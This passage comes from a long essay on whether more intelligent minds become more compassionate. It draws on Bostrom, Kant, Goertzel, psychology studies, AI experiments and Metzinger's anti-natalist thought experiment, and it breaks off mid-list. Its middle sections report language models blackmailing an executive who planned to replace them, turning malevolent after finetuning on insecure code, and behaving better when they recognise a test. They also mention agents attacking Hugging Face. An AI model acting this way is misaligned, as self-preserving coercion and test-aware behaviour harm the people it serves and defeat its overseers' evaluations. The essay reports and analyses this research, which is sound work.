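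Bostrom thinks a mind would usually have a reason not to change its goals as it became more intelligent. A mind whose goal is to count sand can predict that it would count less if it came to care about people. Judged by its current goal, the change would be a mistake. He allows exceptions, however, such as a mind whose final goal is to become motivated by compassion, much as many people want to be kinder than they are. More intelligence could well make such a mind more compassionate, because it would get better at changing itself, but somebody would first have to give it that goal.

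### Kant's side

Moral realism is the view that there are moral truths that don't depend on what anybody happens to want or think. Some realists also believe that a mind can't fully grasp these truths and remain unmoved. Put together, these views give a reason for hope:

1. There are moral truths.
2. A sufficiently rational mind will recognise them.
3. A mind that fully recognises a moral truth is moved to act on it.
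4. Greater intelligence brings greater rationality.
5. So a sufficiently intelligent mind will act morally.
6. Acting morally includes caring about the suffering of others.
7. So a sufficiently intelligent mind will be compassionate.

Chalmers traces the general idea to Immanuel Kant, who held that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. If that is right, and intelligence correlates with rationality, then an intelligence explosion should bring "a morality explosion along with it". The resulting minds would be supermoral as well as superintelligent, and presumably benign.

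Chalmers points out several ways to resist this argument. A mind might be intelligent without being rational, like Parfit's man, in which case step 4 fails. Kant may also have meant a special kind of rationality that already includes morality, and skill at planning might not lead to that. Or intelligence might affect a mind's values without making them more moral. Chalmers leans toward Hume, though he says he can't be certain. He also doubts the common assumption in these discussions that every AI would keep its goals separate from its reasoning. It isn't obvious that human minds work that way either.

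Bostrom replies to the realist that an agent could be superb at achieving its ends yet lack whatever faculty it needs to comprehend moral truths. This is consistent but a little too convenient, because it protects the thesis by letting intelligence exclude anything that might cause trouble for it. A realist can reasonably ask why a mind that outdoes us in physics, psychology and philosophy would fail to understand this one subject. The best reply is probably that such a mind could know every argument in ethics and predict which ones would persuade us, but treat them all as facts about how humans talk. To rule that out, the realist needs step 3, which people have found the hardest step to establish.

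A realist might point out that moral arguments helped persuade people to abolish slavery. But those people could already feel for others, and the arguments worked partly by making them notice whom they had left out. It is hard to know how the same arguments would have affected a mind that had never felt for anybody.

Step 6 needs more attention than it usually gets, because Kant himself wouldn't have accepted it without changes. He thought that an act has moral worth when a person does it from duty, and his example was a man who has lost all sympathy through his own sorrows but helps others anyway. He also thought we have no direct duties to animals, and that cruelty to them is wrong mainly because it makes us treat people worse. So a superintelligence that was perfectly moral by Kant's standard might help us without compassion, and might not think a pig's pain matters in itself. The pig's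 pain would matter in itself if the moral truths are utilitarian ones, about reducing suffering wherever it occurs. Even if we were sure that superintelligent minds would discover the moral truth, we couldn't infer that they would be compassionate without knowing what that truth is.

Relying on this argument would be risky, though it isn't foolish and nobody has refuted moral realism. If we leave compassion out of an AI because we expect it to become compassionate on its own, and we are wrong, we may not get another try. Building compassion in would waste some effort if the AI would have developed it anyway.

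### What is possible and what is likely

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who leads the open-source project OpenCog, thinks the orthogonality thesis is a strange thing to worry about. He writes that the laws of thermodynamics would in principle allow your head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken with a passion for the writings of Chairman Mao, yet nobody worries about this. *Superintelligence* (Goertzel, 2015) argues that what matters is which goals very intelligent minds are likely to have in the actual universe.

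He also doubts that "any level of intelligence" means very much, because there are many kinds of intelligence, with no single sensible way to rank them, and some may be hopeless at pursuing certain goals. This is a fair criticism of how Bostrom draws the graph. But it doesn't show that greater intelligence brings greater compassion unless the kinds of intelligence people will build are bad at pursuing uncompassionate goals in particular, and so far there is no sign of that.

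Goertzel's better argument concerns where minds come from. Some writers reason that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about humans. Goertzel agrees that it might well not, but he argues that "an artificial mind engineered and taught by humans is not random", and neither are its descendants. Similarly, very few of the possible arrangements of ten thousand bricks are houses, but most large collections of bricks in a city are houses because people arranged them that way.

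This seems right, so the orthogonality thesis alone can't show that an uncaring superintelligence is probable. Bostrom doesn't claim that it can. He says the thesis concerns what is logically possible, and adds in a footnote that it doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence a particular goal, such as respecting humans, would be easy. But builders produce houses reliably because they know what they want and can see whether they have it, and a house doesn't redesign itself after they leave. Goertzel would need similar conditions to hold for superintelligence.

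Goertzel thinks that minds redesign themselves. He cites the researcher David Weinbaum, known as Weaver, who told him that "competence and goal co-evolve and co-determine each other". As a child grows up, for example, her interests change along with her abilities. An AI that always kept its original goals could not develop in this way, and Goertzel suspects that it would lose out to rivals that were free to create successors unlike themselves. He therefore finds it very unlikely that a superintelligence would devote itself to anything as stupid as turning the universe into paperclips.

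That last claim depends on calling the goal stupid. It is stupid by our standards, but a mind that wanted only paperclips would think the same of our goals. Goertzel could reply that he is describing how complex systems organise themselves, and that such a narrow goal wouldn't survive the process. That may be true, but compassion might not survive it either. He accepts that an AI that starts with human-friendly goals and modifies itself freely will probably stop pursuing them at some point, and he thinks it very hard to say what would replace them. He would rather build AIs that are cooperative by nature than give them a fixed goal, and he hopes they will stay open to our feedback.

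Although Bostrom is considered the pessimist, his view offers more security than Goertzel's if designers succeed the first time in making a superintelligence compassionate. Bostrom's view implies that it would have a strong reason to protect its compassion, while Goertzel's implies that it may outgrow it.

Goertzel also suggested that people could test some of these fears on AIs less intelligent than humans. Such experiments weren't practical when he wrote this, but researchers have since run quite a few. They also have much older evidence about another species.

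### Are more intelligent people kinder?

*Of Anchors & Sails* (Stanek and Ones, 2023), a collection of meta-analyses, is the largest body of evidence. It pooled results on how 79 personality traits relate to 97 mental abilities, and reports a correlation of 0.26 between compassion and general mental ability, from 17 samples totaling 357,568 people. The correlation was 0.21 before correction for the unreliability of the tests, according to the tables in *Intelligence-Personality Relations* (Stanek and Ones, 2023).

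A correlation of 0.26 is respectable for this kind of research, but it is weak enough that many highly intelligent people may not be especially compassionate. If intelligence and compassion both follow a bell curve, people in the top 0.1% for intelligence would, on average, just about reach the top 20% for compassion. Nearly one in five of them would be less compassionate than the average person.

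There are reasons to doubt even this number. The same tables give a slightly negative correlation (−0.07) between compassion and fluid ability, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems by reasoning, but a positive one (0.13) for inductive reasoning, which is part of fluid ability. Agreeableness, the broader trait that includes compassion, has essentially no relation to general ability (−0.01 in 375 samples). Also, more than 350,000 people came from only 17 samples, so most of them are probably from one giant survey, most likely Project Talent, the largest in the database. Stanek and Ones (2023), in *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent*, report that most of their results hardly change without that survey, but that those that do tend to get weaker.

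Smaller studies point in different directions:

- Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Mindfulness may be associated with less prosocial engagement among high intelligence individuals*, gave 759 Chinese students a test of fluid intelligence and a questionnaire about helping family, friends and strangers. The scores correlated at 0.29, and a little over a quarter of the link ran through empathy.
- Colom and Shih Ma (2024), in *Cognitive Ability, Personality, and Psychopathology*, tested 299 Spanish students, mostly women, and found that the abler ones were less agreeable (−0.24).
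- Babić Čikeš and Tomašić Humer (2023), in *Ability and Trait Emotional Intelligence*, asked whether emotional skill in particular goes with helping. Among 331 students, those who rated themselves highly on emotional intelligence also reported helping more. Those who did well on actual tests of it did not.

The last result suggests that questionnaires can mislead. People who think well of themselves may choose the generous answer to every question, however they behave. This can't fully explain the Chinese result, because that study measured intelligence with a test. But the result is still a correlation between how well people solve puzzles and how much they say they help others.

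The Chinese study also found that the link depended on mindfulness, the habit of attending to the present moment without judging it. Among the less mindful students, the more intelligent ones reported helping more, but among the most mindful, they reported helping slightly less. The evidence for this reversal is weaker than it appears, because the paper reports a p-value below 0.001 but its test statistic implies about 0.03. The authors suggest that accepting things as they are may make intelligent people less inclined to change them.

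Psychopaths are, on average, only slightly less intelligent than other people. If intelligence reliably made people care, the gap should be much larger. *Untangling Intelligence, Psychopathy, Antisocial Personality Disorder, and Conduct Problems* (Sánchez de Ribera et al., 2019) reports an average correlation of about −0.07 between psychopathy and intelligence, which explains half a percent of the variation. Intelligence therefore offers little protection against psychopathy, and the popular image of the psychopath as an evil genius is also wrong. Stanek and Ones report correlations with general ability of 0.03 for narcissism and 0.01 for Machiavellianism (a cynical readiness to manipulate people).

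### Cooperation without kindness

*Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016) reports an experiment in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma for money. In each round, two players each chose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, each earned 48 units, and if both defected, each earned 25. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the other earned 12. After each round there was a 75 percent chance that the same pairs would play again. Otherwise, everyone moved to a new partner. Across the different versions of the experiment, 792 people took part, mainly students.

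The researchers gave everyone an intelligence test beforehand, then put high scorers and low scorers in separate sessions without telling them why. The two groups cooperated about equally often with their first few partners, but the high-scoring groups ended up cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time and the low-scoring groups about 40 percent.

Kindness had little to do with the high scorers' greater cooperation. When the researchers asked players afterwards whether they had cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice, the two groups gave similar answers. The low scorers differed mostly in defecting after both players had just cooperated, which gained them 2 units immediately but ended a profitable partnership. The high scorers were, if anything, quicker to punish a defector. Agreeable people cooperated more at first, but the effect wore off.

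A further version shows why the high scorers cooperated. The researchers cut the chance of another round to 50 percent, and cooperation was low in both groups in all but one session. Comparing two simple strategies roughly explains why: always defect, or cooperate until the other player defects and then defect for good. Two players who use the second strategy earn 48 each per round. With a 75 percent chance of continuing, a game lasts four rounds on average, so each expects 192. Someone who always defects against such a player earns 50 in the first round and 25 in each later round, for an expected total of 125. Against a constant defector, the cooperator loses 13 units in the first round and nothing after that.

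Trying to cooperate therefore pays if the chance p that the partner is a cooperator satisfies

p × (192 − 125) > (1 − p) × 13

which means p above about 16 percent. With a 50 percent chance of continuing, the totals are 96 and 75, and p has to be above 38 percent. The high scorers seem to have been good at noticing when cooperation pays. That is a valuable skill, and a world of minds that have it may be a peaceful one, as long as each of them has something to gain from the others.

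We might not have much to offer a superintelligence. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues tested what happens when players know how intelligent their partners are. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation fell because more intelligent players trusted less intelligent partners less. In another game, where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, the more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they preferred, at least when the difference in payoffs was small. All of these players could understand the rules. Mice have gained little from humans' talent for cooperation, and a mind as far above us as we are above mice would find us even less useful as partners than the less intelligent players were.

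### Changing compassion by itself

In people, compassion and intelligence seem fairly easy to change separately, which would be surprising if compassion came with intelligence. In *Compassion Training Alters Altruism and Neural Responses to Suffering*, Weng and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 41 adults to two weeks of practice, half an hour a day. One group practised wishing others free from suffering, while the other learned to reinterpret upsetting events to feel less bad about them.

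Afterwards, everyone watched a player with $10 give $1 to someone who had nothing. Each participant could then spend up to $5 of their own money to make that player hand over twice the amount spent. The compassion group spent $1.14 on average and the others $0.62. The study is small, but spending money is better evidence of compassion than answering a questionnaire, and random assignment makes it unlikely that one group was kinder to begin with. Two weeks of wishing others well probably did not make these people much more intelligent.

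These correlations tell us very little about minds unlike ours. Everybody in the studies had a human brain, a human childhood and, with rare exceptions, the ability to feel for others. If intelligent people are slightly kinder, this may be because good schools and secure families produce both qualities, or because intelligence helps people make better use of sympathies that evolution had already provided. An AI needn't have any of these things. Still, the existence of highly intelligent people who are cruel is enough to show that human-level intelligence doesn't guarantee compassion, even in minds that start with these advantages.

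### What happens when people train an AI to be bad at one thing

Language models are closer to the minds in question, and researchers can run experiments on them that no ethics committee would allow on students. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes without warning the user. None of the examples mentioned ethics, people or politics.

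The researchers then asked the model about quite different subjects. It sometimes answered that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice to someone who said they were bored. On a set of eight questions, it gave malevolent answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. It kept most of its general ability.

When the user in the training examples instead asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model learned to write the same code but didn't turn nasty. The difference apparently came from what sort of character would write such code in each case. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), reports that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore a model's good behaviour.

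This is about as direct a test of the orthogonality thesis as anyone can currently run. The same network, with nearly the same abilities, seemed benevolent or malevolent depending on a small amount of extra training. But the result also gives some support to Goertzel and Weinbaum, because the model's apparent values didn't vary independently. Training that changed how it wrote code also changed its attitude to humanity. If bad traits occur together, perhaps good ones do too, and an AI that learned real care in one area might extend it to others. This link between traits would make compassion easier to train into an AI, but also easier to lose.

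### Do more capable models behave better?

Several tests let us roughly check whether more capable models are kinder, and the pattern is not simple.

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, then inferred what preferences would explain the choices. Larger models had more consistent preferences, but not obviously more compassionate ones. GPT-4o's choices implied that a life in one country was worth several times as much as a life in another. Consistent preferences need not be compassionate, since Bostrom's hypothetical AI whose only goal is to count grains of sand would have them too.

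*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) tested 16 models by having each handle a fictional company's email. Each model could learn from the emails that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most capable model, blackmailed him in 96 percent of the trials. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model from Google, did so equally often, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent. The scenario pushed the models towards blackmail by closing off gentler options, so these rates don't estimate how often they would do it in ordinary office work. Still, the more capable models' reasoning clearly didn't stop them from blackmailing him in most trials.

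Newer models do better on this test. Anthropic reported a few months later that Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever resorted to blackmail. This can't be credited to the model's intelligence, because Anthropic had also changed how it trained the model's behaviour and had good reason to fix a failure that newspapers had covered. Isolating the effect of ability would require comparing models of different ability that had received the same moral training, which is rarely possible from outside a laboratory. The general trend is also unclear. OpenAI's agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were far more capable than any of the models above, and they apparently didn't give enough weight to the people affected to stop.

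Animals make a good test of compassion because they aren't a model's customers and can't complain about its answers. In *What do Large Language Models Say About Animals?*, Kanepajs and colleagues (2025) put more than 4,000 questions to leading models, some from Reddit and some invented, and had other models judge whether each answer was likely to increase or reduce harm to animals. The scores differed a good deal between models and between kinds of animal. They are useful evidence about what models write, but they don't show whether a model would act to help an animal.

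### Kind words and kind motives

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people like replies that sound caring. A model would learn to sound caring under this training whether or not anything in it amounted to concern. So when a chatbot tells a grieving person how sorry it is, the words are very weak evidence of a compassionate motive. (They aren't evidence against one either. Kind people say the same things.)

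We judge people's compassion by what they do when helping requires a sacrifice, or when they think nobody is watching. Weng's experiment used the first method, and researchers have begun to try the second on AI. In one variant of the blackmail test, Lynch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 consider whether it was being tested. It blackmailed the executive in about 55 percent of the trials in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in under 7 percent of those in which it concluded that it was a test.

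Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved much better, was also much better at recognising tests, and its responses often mentioned that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers tried suppressing the patterns inside the model that seemed to represent this recognition. Misbehaviour then became more common in some of the tests, though not enough to suggest that recognising tests explained the whole improvement. Good behaviour in tests is harder to interpret in more intelligent models. A less intelligent model that behaves well in a test probably behaves well elsewhere, because it can't distinguish tests from ordinary use, whereas a very intelligent one may behave well because it is compassionate or because it can work out what the examiner wants to see.

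Compassion includes a motive to relieve suffering, and such a motive shows up as a stable tendency to help across very different situations, even when other goals conflict with helping. Researchers can test a model for this tendency without deciding whether it feels anything. Some current models pass many of these tests but fail others for reasons that nobody fully understands.

### Possible, likely, and buildable

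The claim that a superintelligence could lack compassion has the best support. Some intelligent people lack it, a language model seemed to lose it after training on a few thousand examples of bad code, and no known mechanism would force compassion on a mind once it reached some higher level of intelligence. A moral realist can still say that only minds far above ours would find moral truth irresistible. The fact that no experiment on people or present AI could refute this is a reason to give it some weight, but a stronger reason not to rely on it.

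It is much harder to say how likely an uncaring superintelligence is, and any precise probability would be a guess. Goertzel is right that the range of possible minds tells us almost nothing about the ones companies will build. Companies train their models on human writing and then train them to be helpful, so it would be surprising if the results resembled a random draw from that range. But companies also reward models for completing tasks, and Proto's students illustrate that a mind can learn from tasks to cooperate very well without caring about anybody.

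People have made modest progress in building compassion deliberately. Two weeks of practice changed how a few dozen adults spent their money, and further training has made AI models behave better on tests that earlier models failed badly. Both results suggest that compassion, or at least compassionate behavior, responds more to deliberate effort than to gains in intelligence. Nobody yet has a way to check for the concern behind that behavior in a mind that understands the test.

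## Would more intelligence and more compassion be enough?

Even if somebody solves that problem, and the minds that come out of the Singularity meet the standard of being more intelligent and more compassionate than ours, the resulting world could be terrible. If it is good, the reason might be something other than their intelligence and compassion. It also isn't clear yet how to compare two worlds by this standard.

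### How to add up

Suppose 100 people each have an intelligence of 1 on an imaginary scale. If everyone rises to 1.2, the mean is 1.2. If one person rises to 100 and the other 99 don't change, the mean is 1.99. Anyone who judges by the mean should therefore prefer one genius and 99 unchanged people, while anyone who judges by the person in the middle should prefer the modest improvement for everyone.

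The mean can also rise without anybody improving. If half the people are at 1 and half at 2, the mean rises from 1.5 to 2 when the lower half die. The total doesn't have this fault, but it increases with the number of people, so 300 people at 0.5 have a higher total than 100 people at 1.2.

The choice matters because intelligence gives people power over one another. *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* warns that intelligent machines could end the roughly equal distribution of intelligence in society, and calls for a political movement to regulate the machines' motives. Cortese, in *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, wants to keep humans and AI roughly equal by enhancing people after each round of AI self-improvement. That would rule out the lone genius, but rivals could easily overtake a developer who paused each time to let people catch up.

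There is a further problem with combining the two qualities. Compare two invented minds, on scales where a person today has 1 for each:

| Mind | Intelligence | Compassion | Sum | Product | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brilliant but cold | 10 | 0.5 | 10.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Balanced | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The cold mind has the higher sum and the higher product, although it is only half as compassionate as a person today. Multiplying the scores is therefore not enough to protect us from brilliant, uncaring minds. The balanced mind ranks higher if we compare each mind's lower score, but only in these units. If we divide both intelligence scores by ten, the cold mind's lower score is 0.5 and the balanced mind's is 0.2, so the cold mind ranks higher.

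The simplest rule follows the proposal literally and requires both intelligence and compassion to exceed ours. Under this rule, the balanced mind passes and the cold one fails, whatever units we use. But the rule treats a mind that scores 1.01 on both the same as one that scores 50 on both. It also doesn't specify whether every mind has to pass, only the average one, or only the most powerful.

### Compassion for whom?

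The psychologist Paul Bloom argued in *Against Empathy* (2016) that feeling other people's pain can make us worse at helping them. He compares empathy to a spotlight, which directs help to where it is needed but lights up only a small area. A review of the book in The American Scholar, also titled *Against Empathy*, gives the example of a baby who has fallen down a well. It is easy to feel for her but hard to feel for the billions of people whose lives climate change will ruin. Bloom (2017), in *Empathy and Its Discontents*, adds that empathy is insensitive to the number of people affected and can motivate cruelty, presumably because someone who feels a victim's pain may want to hurt whoever caused it.

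A superintelligence with these faults would be alarming. But Bloom recommends compassion instead of empathy, according to *The dark side of empathy* in Yale Alumni Magazine. The proposal also asks for compassion, so his argument mostly supports it.

Västfjäll, Erlandsson and colleagues (2017), in *Empathy and its discontents*, a commentary on Bloom's paper, reply that we should be equally discontented with empathy and compassion. They discuss psychic numbing, in which people care less about each victim as the number of victims grows. If concern grew only as the square root of the number of victims, a million victims would get a thousand times as much concern as one victim, so each would get a thousandth as much. This could happen as easily to a mind that wishes the victims well as to one that shares their pain.

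The best answer is that an intelligent mind that cares about one victim can multiply, which gives it a reason to help a million victims first. But it also has to act on that reason when its feelings favor the one. Bloom himself, in a passage reprinted in Yale Alumni Magazine's *Quoted*, connects being a good person with compassion and kindness "along with intelligence, self-control, and a sense of justice", and the standard includes neither self-control nor a sense of justice.

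Even an impartial mind needs to know which beings to consider. Pearce includes everything that can feel, and thinks that billions of factory-farmed animals spend most of their lives in a state worse than feeling nothing. He also doubts that a benevolent superintelligence would want "omnivorous killer apes in our current guise" to walk the Earth. So a superintelligence might leave an enormous amount of animal suffering in place if it cared only about people, but it might not want humans around if it cared about all animals.

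Digital minds could make the numbers far larger. Beckers notes that some writers worry about the harm people could do to a conscious AI, as well as the harm it could do to them. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has long argued for a moratorium on creating artificial consciousness. In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)* (2017), he describes the smallest unit of suffering as any moment in which a conscious system has an unpleasant experience and identifies with it. Software is easy to copy, and if a billion copies of a program each suffered for one minute, the total would be about 1,900 years of suffering.

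Nobody knows whether programs can suffer. If a compassionate superintelligence multiplied the number of programs by the probability that they are conscious, a trillion programs with a 1 percent chance would count for as much as ten billion people, more than are alive today. It might then devote itself mainly to programs that are not conscious. It would also have to weigh the intensity of suffering against the number of beings who suffer. Pearce asks whether the torture of one vast mind would be worse than a trillion separate pinpricks, and considers the right trade-off an open question even for a convinced utilitarian.

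Including everything that can suffer still seems the best policy, since it doesn't exclude any victim by definition. But it may make humans a minor concern.

### Kind people who don't let you choose

Compassionate people often overrule those they care for. Parents take matches away from toddlers, and a superintelligence might see all of us as toddlers. If it calculated that a climber had a one in fifty chance of dying on a mountain, it could stop her out of concern.

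A defender of the standard can answer that a mind that really understood the climber would know how much she would hate being stopped, and would usually leave her alone. This is a good answer if she would notice the interference. But a powerful machine could stop her without her noticing, by arranging bad weather whenever she planned a climb or by adjusting her brain until she preferred gardening. She would suffer very little, so compassion would give the machine only a weak reason not to interfere.

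Yudkowsky thinks people lose something important in such cases. In *31 Laws of Fun*, his 2009 advice for anyone who wants to imagine a better world, he writes that citizens should not be "the pawns of more powerful gods, still less their sculpted material". He suggests a world whose designers choose good, stable rules at the start, apply them equally to everybody, and then don't steer anybody's life. He would also keep vastly superior minds out of people's way, because most people don't like being overshadowed.

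He doesn't think more choice is always better. If people could get a dangerously addictive drug at any moment, a single lapse could ruin a life. He proposes that the more dangerous an option is, the harder it should be to unlock, so that anyone able to unlock it probably understands the danger. Someone compassionate and intelligent would be well suited to designing these locks. Whether people are free depends on what the designer may do to them afterwards.

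It is clearer to add freedom to the standard, and admit that it sometimes conflicts with compassion, than to insist that real compassion includes respect for other people's choices. The second approach changes the meaning of "compassion" to cover a good it had left out, much as Singularity Utopia did with "intelligence".

### The genie that does exactly what you say

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) test moral principles with a thought experiment. A genie announces that it will return in fifty years, when you must give it a consistent set of moral principles that it will enforce throughout the universe forever. They call the genie a Golem Genie, after the creature in Jewish folklore that did exactly as it was told. It is powerful enough to reach its goals by methods nobody expects, and it follows its instructions literally, without any common sense.

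- If you ask it to minimise human suffering, it finds a painless way to kill everybody.
- If you ask it to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with tiny minds that repeat the most pleasant possible experience.
- If you ask it to satisfy human desires, it rewires people so that all they want is to lie quietly on the ground. Building a utopia would be harder, because people's present desires conflict with one another and even with themselves.

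Adding rules may not help. If a rule such as "do not harm humans" is separate from the machine's goals, it is an obstacle for a superintelligent mind to get around. If the rule is one of the goals, somebody has to define "harm" and "humans" exactly.

Compassion is concern for the sufferer, not for a quantity of suffering, though minimising suffering sounds uncomfortably similar. A nurse who wants a patient's headache to end doesn't consider killing him. This is a good defence of a mind that already has compassion, but the genie has none. The thought experiment is a warning to engineers who try to define compassion as a number for a machine to minimise.

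The warning about literal wording is weaker than it was in 2012. Engineers now train language models on vast numbers of examples, and the models handle vague instructions fairly well. Muehlhauser and Helm had already objected that a machine learning from examples may pick up the wrong pattern. They cite a much-repeated story, possibly a legend, about an army that trained a neural network to spot tanks in a forest. All the photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those without on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Similarly, if the people in a machine's examples always thanked their helpers, it might learn to seek thanks.

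### Would a compassionate mind want anyone to exist?

Metzinger imagines a superintelligence with none of the genie's faults. It is better than we are even at moral thinking, and it is altruistic and respects our values. He even suggests that compassion "may actually be a very high form of intelligence". The machine reasons roughly like this:

1. People value happiness for all sentient beings.
2. But living creatures suffer far more than they notice, and almost never achieve even a neutral balance between good and bad experiences.
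3. Suffering isn't just the opposite of joy. It has a special urgency, which is why people think it more pressing to help someone in pain than to make a happy person happier. Minimising suffering is therefore an even higher human value than maximising happiness.
4. Nobody can suffer from not existing.
5. So non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth.
6. People can't see this because evolution has given them an "existence bias", which makes them do almost anything to go on living.

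The machine then decides to act benevolently. Metzinger doesn't specify what it would do, but he pictures it gently trying to persuade us. Anti-natalists, who consider coming into existence a harm, generally ask people to stop having children and don't call for killing anyone. Metzinger expects that humans would declare war on the machine anyway. He means the scenario to show that a purely ethical machine could conceivably reach an anti-natalist conclusion, and he stresses that it is not a prediction.

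Most of the argument depends on step 2, which Metzinger admits might be false. Step 2 is also hard to test. If a woman says her life is good, he can attribute her answer to existence bias. He may be right, but then he needs other evidence of how good her life is, and nobody can reliably measure that from her brain.

Step 3 also needs more support, because suffering can matter more than joy without always outweighing it. Suppose a life contains 10 units of joy and 3 of suffering. If suffering counts double, the balance is still positive, at 10 − 6 = 4. It becomes negative only if suffering counts more than three and a third times as much as joy. Metzinger leaves open whether the machine would give relief from suffering absolute priority or only extra weight. With absolute priority, no amount of joy could justify a new life that contained any suffering. Step 5 is also odd, because someone who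 never exists has no interests to serve.

Pearce wants to end suffering without ending life. He argues that a mind needs feelings that respond to good and bad news, but that none of these feelings has to be unpleasant. Suppose your moods range from −10 to 10, and biotechnology moves the range to between 70 and 90. Burning your hand would lower your mood from 85 to 72, which would make you pull your hand away, but you would still feel better than on the best day of your old life. A constant level of bliss wouldn't work, because nothing would move you to act. Pearce therefore proposes life based on "gradients of bliss", and says you could keep your existing preferences, such as Mozart over Morrissey.

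If this is possible, step 2 will be false in the future. Metzinger considers a similar scenario, in which the superintelligence helps people rebuild their brains. But he points out that even if every human became a vegan Buddha, wild animals would go on suffering, and perhaps not even a superintelligence could free them. Pearce hopes to help wild animals too, though he expects the politics to take centuries. A mind that wanted only to minimise suffering would choose a quick end to sentient life over those centuries of pain.

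So Pearce can show that compassion doesn't require an empty world, but he can't persuade a mind that gives no weight to joy. He thinks idealists are more likely than misanthropes to wipe out humanity, and gives the example of compassionate people with expertise in bioweapons or AI who want only to minimise suffering.

Giving joy full weight could also lead to the end of intelligent life. Somebody who wants as much happiness as possible may want to turn all available matter into "utilitronium", whatever arrangement of matter produces the most bliss.

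### What else makes a world good?

Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as three human qualities whose loss would remove most of the future's value. Sympathy is close to compassion, but intelligence isn't on the list, and boredom may seem a strange choice.

Yudkowsky (2009), in *Value is Fragile*, imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, by which he means the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. A second mind wants to feel that it has made a discovery or helped a friend, but doesn't care whether it really has. Neither mind need suffer, so a compassionate onlooker who cared only about suffering would have no reason to intervene.

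Yudkowsky argues that intelligence alone would not keep a mind seeking novelty. A critic could object that repeating yourself is a bad way to find something better, but he answers that a mind exploring only for that reason would stop once further searching probably wasn't worth the effort. It would then repeat its best method forever. People also want variety for its own sake. Few of us would eat our favourite meal every day for life, even if we were sure there was no better one.

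He concludes that a future that doesn't inherit human values in detail "will contain almost nothing of worth". That seems too strong, because it treats goods like numbers multiplied together, where a single zero makes the whole product zero. People who were happy and fond of one another but relived the same lovely day would be missing a great deal, but their world would surely be better than a heap of paperclips. Your neighbour's values differ from yours in some details, and you probably don't think a future he designed would be worthless. The more modest claim that there are several basic goods, and that relieving suffering doesn't secure all of them, is enough to challenge the standard.

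Yudkowsky calls his study of the more enjoyable ones fun theory. *Fun Theory* justifies this study partly by citing a complaint from George Orwell and others that writers can't imagine a utopia where anybody would want to live. In an early version, *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), he asks whether superhuman minds would run out of fun. A Rubik's Cube is fun until you know how to solve it, and a more intelligent mind would also see the four-dimensional version as more of the same. But he argues that each rise in intelligence opens up more new problems than it spoils, as the rise from apes to humans did. He admits he can't prove this. If he is right, more intelligence would make life more interesting, which is a point in favour of the standard.

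His later advice is to give people better challenges rather than easier lives. They should do things with their own strength and become stronger over time. He would consider keeping some pain. Touching a hot stove might still give you a blister, but a two-second lapse of attention would never put you in a wheelchair.

He also notices that a good world would have few victims to rescue. In 2002 he wondered how altruism could survive there, and suggested that you might help someone you love to conquer a kingdom in an online game. This is awkward for a standard based on compassion, because the more suffering people relieve, the less need there is for compassion, and something else has to make life worth living.

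Greater intelligence and compassion would not guarantee justice either. Suppose a superintelligence gives an unhappy colleague the credit for your discovery, and alters the records so that you believe he made it first. You are slightly disappointed and he is overjoyed. The superintelligence has reduced suffering, but it has wronged you.

A defender could widen compassion into a wish for others to flourish, but someone would then have to specify what flourishing is. A good answer would probably mention freedom, knowledge, variety, enjoyment and justice, and the definition of a successful outcome would then depend mostly on that list.

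### Running out of reasons to act

In *The Singularity and the Fixed Point* (MIT Technology Review, 2009), Ed Boyden, a brain engineer at MIT, worries that an intelligence explosion might "quickly sputter out" if the machines' motivation doesn't grow with their intelligence. His example is Marvin, the robot in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, who is enormously intelligent but mostly sits around and complains.

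Boyden contrasts the Singularity with a fixed point, which in mathematics is a value that a repeated operation leaves unchanged. If the operation is to halve a number and add 1, the fixed point is 2. Any other starting number gets closer to 2 with each repetition, so 10 becomes 6, then 4, 3, 2.5 and so on. Boyden fears that a society could settle down in the same way, for example with lots of people watching videos forever.

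Part of his argument is weak. He imagines a mind that calculates that the sun will burn out in a few billion years and decides to play video games until then. But this discovery would discourage only a mind that wanted its work to last, whereas Bostrom's machine that counts grains of sand might respond by counting faster.

Boyden is more convincing about distraction. Drugs and even e-mail can distract people from what they want by simulating it. Compassion might be vulnerable to this, since a mind that wanted to see people relieved of their suffering might settle for a simulation full of smiling faces.

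There is enough suffering in the world to give a compassionate mind a purpose for a long time, but it would lose that purpose if it ended the suffering. If nobody in Boyden's society of video watchers was suffering, a mind with no other aims would have no reason to disturb them. Boyden thinks technology should steer us away from such dead ends and towards some high goal, though he doesn't specify one.

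### Four outcomes

Here are four possible futures for the 100 people from the first example, who all start at 1 for both qualities. These figures are invented too.

- **A kind ruler.** A machine at 1,000 for both qualities governs the people, who stay as they were. It cures their diseases and settles their quarrels fairly, and they can never remove it.
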